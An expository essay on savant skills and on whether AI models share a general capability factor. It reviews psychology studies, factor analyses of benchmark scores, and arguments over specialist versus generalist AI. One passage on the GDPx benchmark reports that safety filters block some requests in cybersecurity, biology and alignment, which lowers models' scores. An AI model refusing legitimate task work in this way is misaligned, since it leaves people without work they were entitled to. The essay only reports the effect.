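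Norris's model makes it plausible that someone could acquire this skill with little general reasoning ability. But Norris used his own reasoning to break the task into parts. A printed calendar may give a child some of that structure, since it already sets out days within months and months within years.

### What separates savants from other autistic people?

Until 2018 there was little evidence on which of these theories was right, partly because many studies compared savants with people who weren't autistic, so any difference might have come from autism rather than the gift. Hughes and colleagues recruited 44 autistic adults who reported a skill beyond the abilities of the general population, 36 autistic adults who reported none, and 31 adults with neither autism nor such a skill. The average age in each group was about 37. Memory was the most common skill (26), followed by mathematics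 and art (16 each). Only three people could calculate calendar dates.

All three groups filled in online questionnaires about their senses, habits, social lives and ways of thinking. The table compares the two autistic groups.

| Trait | Savants compared with other autistic adults | Who expected savants to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to sounds, lights and other sensations | Higher | Baron-Cohen |
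| Systemising | Higher on a 75-question scale, similar on a short one | Baron-Cohen |
| Technical and spatial interests | Higher | Baron-Cohen |
| Worries, and taking time to get things "just right" | Higher | Simner |
| Other obsessive habits, such as checking | Similar | Simner |
| Attention to detail | No clear difference | Baron-Cohen |
| Focus on parts more than the whole | Similar | Mottron |
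| Social and communication difficulties | Similar | Happé and Vital |

The last row shows the clearest negative result. Hughes and colleagues ran a further analysis to check whether the study was too small to detect a social difference, and it favoured there being none. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, Daniel and Menashe's paper on the families of autistic children, cites earlier research in which autistic people with special abilities tended to have better social skills than other autistic people. Both findings are hard to explain if savants gain their time for practice by ignoring other people.

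Two of the positive results seem to go with the savant skill rather than with autism, because the autistic adults without a skill scored no higher than the non-autistic group on technical and spatial interests or on the "just right" scale. Savants who reported more skills also reported stronger technical and spatial interests (a correlation of 0.43). But that scale includes statements such as "I am fascinated by numbers", which someone may agree with because they are extraordinarily good at mathematics. The traits may therefore result from years of practice as well as cause it.

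The differences are also modest. Hughes and colleagues compared the two autistic groups on 17 scores and found four clear differences. Chance alone would produce about one at the usual significance threshold, so one of the four may well be a fluke. All the participants had answered an email sent to 4,172 people, and nobody tested their skills, so it is unclear how many of the 44 would meet the standard for a prodigious savant.

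Mottron's theory also has some support from task-based studies. Hughes and colleagues cite work by Linda Pring and others in which savants focused on detail more than other autistic people did, but only in tasks that required active involvement. Questionnaires may not detect this kind of difference.

In the second experiment, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to a smaller sample of 13 savants, 10 other autistic adults and 35 non-autistic adults. None of the savants already had the skill, and the three groups were equally good at mental arithmetic. In a session of about 35 minutes, participants learned the rules for a single year, 2015, including which months start on the same weekday. They then named the weekday for 40 dates. Half of the dates were easier because they fell on the same weekday as the date tested just before, in a month that started on the same weekday.

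| Group | Average correct, per 20 questions | Time on easier dates | Time on harder dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savants | 14.7 | 14.4 seconds | 17.8 seconds |
| Other autistic adults | 11.6 | not given | 12.1 seconds |
| Non-autistic adults | 15.4 | 10.4 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

Guessing would have produced about three correct answers in 20. Savants were not significantly more accurate than either group, which counts against Mottron's theory and equally against the idea that savants have a general talent for finding rules. They took much longer, however. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which fits their high scores on getting things "just right". The savants may instead have found the task harder, although their equal arithmetic scores make that less likely. Theories that depend on thousands of hours of practice don't predict an advantage after half an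 hour, so the experiment weakens the alternatives more than it confirms Simner's account.

After one short lesson, the non-autistic adults answered correctly about three-quarters of the time, though only for dates in one year and at more than ten seconds a date. Speed and range distinguish calendar savants, and practice usually improves both.

Simner's account also involves synaesthesia, a condition in which one experience automatically brings on another, such as a letter that always has a colour. Simner and colleagues suggest that savants may rehearse skills that grow out of such experiences. *Is Synaesthesia More Prevalent in Autism Spectrum Conditions?* found higher rates of synaesthesia in autistic people with prodigious skills but not in other autistic people. FC may be an example. He associates musical notes with weekdays and finds certain numbers "nice" or "not nice", but his tics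 made it hard for Bouvet and colleagues to test whether the associations are automatic.

### Skills that appear after brain damage

In Snyder's theory, people become aware of the world only after the brain has sorted it into concepts. Someone looking at a dog is aware of a dog but not of its exact lines and shadows, which the brain keeps out of consciousness because they are no longer needed. Snyder says savants have "privileged access" to this less processed information. He compares their skills to reading something off, which requires no learning.

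Snyder's best evidence comes from people who develop a savant-like skill late in life with no earlier sign of it. He lists dementia, injury to the left temporal lobe, strokes on the left side of the brain, severe illness of the nervous system and hallucinogenic drugs among the causes. These cases are uncommon. At most 38 of the 319 savants in Treffert and Rebedew's registry acquired their skills after childhood.

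The best-studied group has frontotemporal dementia, a family of diseases that gradually destroy the frontal and temporal lobes, impairing behaviour or language. Kaufman describes patients of the neurologist Bruce Miller who suddenly took up painting or music as parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes degenerated. Their pictures were usually realistic or surreal, with no symbolism. *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, a study of 119 people, found that new artistic creativity appeared early in the disease and mostly in patients whose temporal lobes were most damaged. It proposes that the damaged regions normally suppress part of the visual cortex.

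The artistic skill that emerges in some people with frontotemporal dementia looks like the released inhibition that Snyder describes, but the disease also changes what patients want to do. Miller's patients repeated the same design many times, and some felt that a compulsive need to create had taken over their brain. *Beauty in the shadow of neurodegenerative disease* describes patients who may stand at an easel for hours. People who start painting for hours every day usually get better at it, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Losing language may also give patients a reason to make art. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, by Didic et al., includes testimony from a patient's wife, who felt that the patient's art had become a way of communicating.

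It is also hard to know how much skill these patients gain. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* notes that clinical reports of new artistic ability rely on subjective judgements of the patients' work, whereas experiments on creativity usually use set tasks and objective measures. A retired person who had never painted before may also have had more ability than anyone knew.

### Can magnetic pulses bring out savant skills?

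Snyder has tried to produce the same release in healthy people by applying repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation to the left anterior temporal lobe, which helps to store the meanings of words and objects. A coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into one area of the brain, and at low frequencies these temporarily reduce activity there. The table includes a separate experiment from *Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain* (Young, Ridding and Morrell, 2004), which stimulated the neighbouring frontotemporal region.

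| Skill tested | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing animals and faces from memory | 11 | Style changed markedly in 4 |
| Spotting a repeated word in a familiar proverb | The same 11 | 2 of those 4 improved |
| Estimating the number of dots on a screen | 12 | 10 improved straight afterwards, and 8 of the 10 were worse again an hour later |
| Avoiding false memories | 14 | 36% fewer false memories, with true memories intact |
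| Memory, drawing, mathematics and calendar calculation | 17 | 5 improved during stimulation |

The drawing result is weaker than it sounds, because a change of style is not necessarily an improvement. *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003) reports that eight of the 11 people also had placebo stimulation. According to Snyder's later account, those eight included only two of the four people whose drawings changed, and neither of the two changed style under the placebo.

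The result for dots is the strongest. Each person made estimates before stimulation, just after it and an hour later, and went through the same routine with a placebo. If stimulation did nothing, the chance of doing best just after the real pulses would be one in three, and the chance of not doing best just after the placebo would be two in three. The chance of both is

1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

Eight of the 12 people showed this pattern. The probability that at least eight would do so by chance is about 1 in 800, close to Snyder's figure of 1 in 1,000. But these people only guessed more accurately, whereas the neurologist Oliver Sacks saw autistic twins immediately give the exact number of fallen matches, 111.

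The five rows cover at most 54 people in total. Young and colleagues give Snyder's hypothesis some outside support, but 12 of their 17 participants did not improve. Snyder wrote in 2009 that the evidence was preliminary and that independent researchers needed to replicate it. His group has since moved to a different method and a different ability. *Promoting Creativity Through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, a critical review, describes a study in which Richard Chi and Snyder passed weak electric currents through the same region and found that people solved more problems that require a sudden insight, an ability quite different from savant skills such as playing a sonata by ear.

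Privileged access also has trouble explaining the mistakes savants make. Kaufman describes NP, an autistic man with an IQ of about 60, whom John Sloboda and colleagues asked to memorise two unfamiliar piano pieces. One had a clear melody in a conventional key. NP played it almost perfectly after hearing it no more than four times, while several professional pianists did less than half as well. The other piece had fewer notes but no conventional key. A professional pianist could play its first 12 bars by the third attempt, but NP was still making mistakes and refused to go on.

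NP seems to have learned the usual patterns of Western music so thoroughly that he could store a new piece as a variation on them, which is also how experts remember. If he had been memorizing raw sound, the simpler piece should have been easier. His mistakes also fit the music's structure, and he could remember ordinary sentences well despite a poor memory for digits.

Released inhibition is therefore a reasonable explanation for the skills of some patients with brain damage, but a poor one for those of most savants with a developmental condition. Long and often unnoticed practice on highly regular material explains their skills better, especially if the obsessiveness Simner describes motivates the practice. An unusual style of perception may determine which material attracts a child, but there is little evidence that it speeds up learning.

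### Does a gift have a cost?

Snyder's theory depends on a trade-off in which people gain access to detail by losing some access to meaning. This fits the evidence from patients whose left anterior temporal lobe degenerates, who lose the ability to name objects but can still recall their details. Magnetic stimulation of the area can also temporarily impair healthy people's understanding of words and pictures. *Is Reduced Visual Processing the Price of Language?* examines the other side of this trade-off, whether humans gave up some visual ability when they acquired language.

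Baron-Cohen's theory involves a different kind of trade-off. In *The hyper-systemizing, assortative mating theory of autism*, Baron-Cohen (2006) proposes that autistic people's drive to systemise is set too high, so they cope well only with highly regular systems and badly with the changeable social world. But in the study by Hughes and colleagues, autistic adults without a savant skill had the same social difficulties as those with one, so the difficulties come with autism whether or not someone has a gift. Mottron's theory doesn't require a trade-off, since someone can notice that seven notes match seven weekdays without giving anything up.

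Ten years spent practising calendar calculation cannot be spent on anything else. Happé and Vital's version implies that savants practise at the expense of their social skills, but the evidence is against this. In Simner's version, the practice may come with more anxiety. Seven of the 44 savants in Hughes and colleagues' study scored above the threshold for obsessive-compulsive symptoms, compared with two of the 36 other autistic adults and one of the 31 non-autistic adults, though with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance.

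Kaufman writes that developing a savant skill almost never holds back language, social skills or daily living. The American savant Kim Peek, who partly inspired the film *Rain Man*, looks like the clearest case of a gift gained at the expense of other abilities. He memorised roughly 12,000 books but could barely understand a proverb, and he needed help to dress. But Peek was born without the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, so that damage came before he had read a word. Towards the end of his life he became more sociable, made puns and began to play the piano.

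## Do AI models have a general factor of their own?

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, though savants are rare exceptions. The case for generalist AI based on the general factor depends on AI models following a similar pattern. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether they do, using the methods that Spearman and his successors developed for people.

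### Models in place of people

Researchers treat AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the mental tests. They make a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, then analyse the correlations between the columns as psychologists do with people's test scores. Most of this work covers large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text.

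A general factor found this way describes differences between models, as *g* does between people, and it depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. That matters more for AI than for people, because there is no natural population of models to sample at random.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on others, much as people do on mental tests, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. But the researchers settled on three factors instead of one to explain the scores, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word accurately). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. Larger models scored higher on all three. Models with extra training in following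 instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting the next word (−0.50).

Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. The three correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, and in people, Carroll put *g* at the top of his hierarchy because of such correlations between broad abilities. The three-factor solution also fitted the data poorly, and the sample of 29 AI models was too small to settle the number of factors. Seventeen of those models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, often as larger and smaller versions of the same system.

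In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that their main result was a general factor with an average test loading of 0.81, which corresponds to about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac also found a narrower factor shared by tests of knowledge and tests of reading and writing. They left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

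### How strong is the factor?

Later analyses give very different figures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found a weaker factor with a wider mix of benchmarks, including visual puzzles, games and computer-aided design. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variance. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the most similar models.

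Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models written versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating digits backwards, naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, and working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. The first component accounted for only 39% of the variance in scores. At the other extreme, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks.

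These percentages are not directly comparable, because a first component gives a higher percentage than a factor, especially when there are few tests. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between each study's tests, which puts the studies on one scale. Burnell and Kearns report this average. The other figures are estimates that assume all the tests in a study are equally related.

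| Study | Models | Tests | Reported result | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% | 0.66 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest factor, 72% of the variance that tests share | 0.64 |
| Epoch AI | Not given | Up to 39 | First component, about 50% | About 0.5 |
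| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | General factor, 75% | 0.75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% | 0.88 |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | First component, 39% | 0.34 |

On this scale, human mental tests usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the general factor in AI can be weaker or much stronger than the human one. Part of the spread comes from how much the models differ. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age, and the correlation largely disappears within a single year group. Krakauer's 19 models range from Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, to models released after September 2024, which were better at nearly everything.

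The choice of tests matters too. Developers compete on the benchmarks that Haznitrama and Krakauer used, but have little reason to train a model to repeat digits backwards. Some of the psychological tasks may measure little in a language model. When Hou and colleagues asked models to bet on their own answers, 37 of the 54 always placed the same bet, including one that had classified 87% of the items correctly.

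### Has the factor weakened over time?

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores existed, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five of these benchmarks:

- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- GSM8K, made up of school arithmetic problems
- MATH, made up of competition mathematics
- HumanEval, which tests computer programming
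- GPQA Diamond, made up of graduate-level science questions

To remove the effect of steady progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and measured how far each model scored above or below it. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in the individual benchmarks. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. A model that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others, which the general rise in scores can't explain.

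Krakauer also divided the models into periods, and calculated the first component separately in each with four of the benchmarks (leaving out GPQA Diamond).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

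Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest when all the companies were simply building larger models, and weakened when they began to specialise. From late 2024, some models produced long chains of reasoning before answering, while others relied more on what they had learned in training.

The 64% figure for the last period can't support this, because it comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, which removes any real relationship between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, a figure that high would arise by chance more often. The result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none, and Krakauer calls it descriptive.

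The earlier fall looks firmer but is also uncertain. With all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that this must be real divergence, because models released within a few months of each other have almost no time trend. But those shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.72. For any one pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between two groups of seven models is less than one standard error. Averaging over the ten pairs doesn't help much, because all ten come from the same models.

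A ceiling effect could also explain the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models answer nearly every question correctly, the remaining differences between them are small and mostly due to chance. Easy tests cause the same problem in studies of Spearman's law of diminishing returns in people.

Krakauer's "great rotation", a change in how much each benchmark contributes to the general factor, depends on one model, DeepSeek V3. Adding it to the data turns the first component by 6.4 degrees, and removing it from the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees. Even a 6.4-degree turn leaves the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new directions.

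### Are there trade-offs beneath the factor?

Krakauer claims that the general factor hides trade-offs between capabilities. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and that their average was −0.24. He concludes that, once the general factor is removed, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another". If that were true, developers would have to choose which capabilities to improve, as the argument from savants to specialist AI assumes.

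But arithmetic alone makes the average about −0.25. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average across the five benchmarks. Suppose a model scores above the all-model average on every benchmark, by 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. Its own average is 0.8, so the remainders are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The model now seems weak on two benchmarks, although it scored above average on both.

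The remainders *e*₁ to *e*₅ always add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. Averaged over all models, the square contains five variances and twenty covariances (each of the ten pairs counts twice). If every remainder has the same variance *V*, and *C* is the average covariance, then

5*V* + 20*C* = 0

so *C* = −*V*/4, and the average correlation is −0.25. With *n* benchmarks it is −1/(*n* − 1), which makes −0.33 for four.

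This would happen even if the models had no specialisation. If five benchmarks shared one factor equally and otherwise differed only by random error, subtracting the average would give every pair a correlation of −0.25. Human test scores would show the same "trade-offs" if psychologists subtracted the average from them. In the four-benchmark analysis, the average correlation has to be about −0.33, so most pairs will be negative in each period. This would explain Krakauer's observation that four of the six pairs were negative in both the second and third periods.

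After the subtraction, competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, whereas school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at −0.80. The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs are positive, and with 19 models, gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, so there are probably two weak group factors below the general one. Krakauer's statistical test did not confirm a second component, but it could hardly have done so, because the five components must add up to 5, the first was 4.5, and the test required the second to exceed 1.48.

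The two groups may, however, differ in difficulty rather than in the kind of ability they test. School arithmetic and short programming problems are easier than competition mathematics and graduate science, so models improve on the easy pair first and reach the ceiling there just as they start to improve on the hard pair. Tests of similar difficulty can cluster for this reason alone.

The correlations after removing the time trend are a better guide to trade-offs, because they don't have to be negative. The lowest was 0.47, between school arithmetic and graduate science, so models that were unusually good at one for their release date still tended to be good at the other.

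Epoch AI's second component needs the same caution, and it was only borderline significant. It has positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, and Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". Because the first component has only positive weights, any component uncorrelated with it must have some negative ones. The Claude models' high scores therefore mean that they were weaker at mathematics than their overall level would suggest, not that they were bad at it.

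### What could produce it?

Scale is the simplest candidate explanation for a general factor. Larger networks, trained with more computing power on more text, do better on most tasks. Hou and colleagues found that a model's score on the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of its number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the component's share of the variance fell from 39% to 27%.

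Kearns tested for a general factor in 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using 19 tasks that range from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor is an "illusory" stand-in for scale.

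His own results don't go that far. A correlation of 0.48 is still about as strong as the correlations between human tests. When he took account of size in one version of his analysis, he found three factors instead of a single large one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But he found almost the same three factors in a version without size, where he had only transformed the scores to allow for ceilings and guessing. So the transformation, not the addition of size, seems to have split the large factor. All three factors rise with model size, so they probably still have a good deal in common.

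Parameter count is also a poor measure of scale, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they learned from and how much computing power their training used. Some of the correlation that remains after Kearns's adjustment may therefore be due to scale.

Even if scale explained the whole factor, the factor would be a real feature of AI models, and it would have a known cause, which *g* still lacks. Size is one of the main things developers can choose about a model, and increasing it tends to improve many skills together. This is close to what a single-capacity theory predicts, at least for models trained on broad data. A network trained only on chess might not get better at anything else if it were larger.

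Training data could also produce a general factor. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which is useful for many benchmarks at once. Models that have learned more of this text, or learned it better, would tend to score higher across those benchmarks. Data that every model shares equally can't create a correlation, because correlations come from differences between models. This explanation resembles Thomson's sampling theory, with patterns in text in place of mental elements. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) expresses the AI factor as a function of correlations in training data, network design, sensitivity to the wording of questions, and the way models break text into pieces. The list is plausible, but the formula can't be tested as it stands because it leaves out how much each item contributes.

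Shared training methods probably contribute as well. When one company finds a better way to train models, others soon adopt it, so models released at about the same time tend to share improvements. Krakauer's adjustment for release date removes part of this effect, but not the advantage of companies that adopt a method early.

Developers may also improve many separate skills at once because they are all aiming at the same tests. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models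 did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent view, though such spending would make sense if the training transferred well, too.

Epoch AI suggests testing whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has aimed at correlates with the rest. The psychological tasks come close to this, and the results are mixed. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on spatial memory, rule switching and Raven-style pattern puzzles. The models' average scores on these tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, which supports the deep view. But the image version of the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Both figures are imprecise with so few models. Hou and colleagues found a much weaker factor on their 13 tasks, which also suggests that some of the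 factor's strength on familiar benchmarks comes from companies working on all of them.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the groupings of abilities found in people apply to AI models. They sorted their tasks into working memory, control of attention, memory for events, social reasoning, and judging one's own accuracy. Knowing how a model did on the other tasks in a group barely improved predictions for a new family of models, and about 15% of random groupings improved them at least as much. The sample may be too small to detect weak groups, but these results don't suggest that AI models have the broad abilities that Carroll found below *g* in people.

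The causes are hard to separate because a large company has more computing power, more data, better methods and more staff to work on each benchmark. A cleaner test would change one of these while holding the others fixed.

### Measuring generality within one system

These factors all describe groups of models, so none of them measures how general a particular model is. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) pointed out that the systems that perform best on a large set of tasks are not necessarily the most general, and asked whether scores correlate more strongly among the most able or the least able AI systems. If Krakauer's fall is real, it would be an example of Spearman's law in machines.

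A method published in 2021 measures generality in a single system, without comparing it to others. It starts by giving every task a difficulty, *h*. The curve ψ(*h*) shows what share of the tasks at each difficulty the system solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The method then calculates how far the system's successes spread beyond the easiest tasks:

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)

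Generality is 1 divided by the spread. A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and no harder ones has a spread of zero and unlimited generality, even if those tasks are all easy. The next table applies the formulas to three imaginary systems with the same capability.

| System | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All tasks up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Unlimited |
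| Erratic | Half of the tasks up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Savant-like | One task in ten up to difficulty 50 | 5 | 15 | 0.07 |

The measure separates breadth from capability, since people often use "general" to mean both. In tests on people, other animals and AI systems, some individuals had broad abilities without being very capable, and some highly specialised ones were very capable. More capable groups were rarely less general, which is evidence against a version of Spearman's law for individuals. However, the tests predate today's chatbots and measured something different from the correlations Spearman had in mind.

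How uneven an AI system's abilities look depends on both the system and how researchers define difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator. If difficulty means the share of people who fail a task, a system that solves olympiad problems but miscounts objects in a picture will look very uneven. If it means the number of computing steps a task needs, the same system may look more even.

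### The uneven profiles of leading models

The newest evidence on unevenness comes from GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It covers 11 fields that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect to be the most valuable for advanced AI, from chip design and law to research on improving AI itself. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

No model led in every field. Opus 5.5 was best at quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was best at AI research and materials science. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was best at biology and, narrowly, at software engineering. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

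Some of these differences reflect safety filters rather than ability. The filters block some requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), which lowers the scores of several leading models. Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology probably comes from weaker filters. The best available model in cybersecurity was Muse Wonder Full, which was not among the overall leaders.

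GDPx also has few tasks for comparing models within a field, with 206 in total, or about 19 per field if they are evenly divided. With pass-or-fail marking, a score of 12% is about two tasks in a field, so one more success could change which model comes first. But Kan and colleagues found that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses, which random error would not produce. This suggests that a developer's methods have a lasting effect on a model's profile, as Epoch AI found with Claude.

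The rankings changed within the month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 second with 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon fifth with 10.9%. But Astra was weak at software engineering, one of the most commercially important fields on the list.

AI models can share a strong general factor even if the best ones have uneven abilities. When researchers compare several years of releases, the models vary widely, and overall ability accounts for most of the differences between them. The few models near the top have similar overall ability, so they differ largely in their particular strengths, much as some very able adolescents are stronger in mathematics and others in verbal skills.

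## Why would a narrow or a broad AI system do better in principle?

To choose between a narrow and a broad AI system, a developer with limited money, data and computing power needs to know how performance on each task changes as the system covers more tasks. A general factor among existing AI models doesn't show this.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that limited resources favour specialists. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the share for each one shrinks towards nothing. A rival who spends the same energy on a few tasks should do those better. They see the same logic in ecology, where an organism that copes with many environments rarely has the ideal genes for any one of them, and in markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear. But the market analogy can also support generalists,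 since supermarkets have replaced many butchers and bakers.

Another of their arguments is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Suppose a network has a single adjustable connection, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* − 3)² on task B. If it learns only A, it sets *w* to 1 and makes no error on that task. If it learns both, examples of A push *w* down and examples of B push it up, so it settles on *w* = 2 and has an error of 1 on each task.

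A larger network with two connections can avoid this conflict by using one for each task, if it can tell the tasks apart. Negative transfer is therefore partly due to the network being too small.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point to planning, or finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the worst case, planning problems become too hard for any computer as they grow. A system that plans in only one kind of environment can exploit that environment's regularities and avoid the worst cases.

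They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of what focus can achieve. For jobs that need several skills, they would connect separate specialist systems. Their one large exception is that a broad system might match a specialist if it develops specialised parts of its own.

### Can anything finite be general?

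The paper followed a public argument in December 2025 between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts the exchange. LeCun said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion, and that people play chess badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant a design that could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The standard model of such a design is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.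 He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of task it learns. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither universal intelligence nor the general kind that Hassabis describes. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

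Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and a full list of answers needs one bit for each. A system with 10¹⁵ bits of memory, about 125 terabytes, can't store the list for most such tasks.

But this limit applies equally to a system that only plays chess. Nearly all of these tasks are also arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis describes what a design could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe how much of everything conceivable a finite system can learn. Neither claim measures how much a system loses on one useful task by learning others.

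The two sides also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any useful task. They accept that this requires generic knowledge, so their ideal specialist would start with a broad base of knowledge.

### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no free lunch theorem, a family of results that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for learning from examples. Averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes, every learning method is right exactly half the time on unseen examples.

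An example with three points shows why. Each point is labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. In the table, the "same" learner guesses that the third label matches the second, the "opposite" learner guesses that it differs, and the "always 1" learner guesses 1 regardless of the first two labels.

| Labels of the three points | "Same" learner | "Opposite" learner | "Always 1" learner |
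|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Total right | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

A cleverer rule can't do better. After a learner has seen the labels 0 and 1, for example, the only labellings left are 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, so any guess about the third label will be right for one and wrong for the other.

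This doesn't favour narrow systems, because a narrow learner also scores 50% on average. A learner does better only if some labellings are more common than others and its assumptions match the common ones. The theorem doesn't require a different assumption for each task. If neighbouring points have the same label nine times out of ten, the "same" learner will be right 90% of the time, whether the points are successive days of rain or sunshine or neighbouring dots in a photograph.

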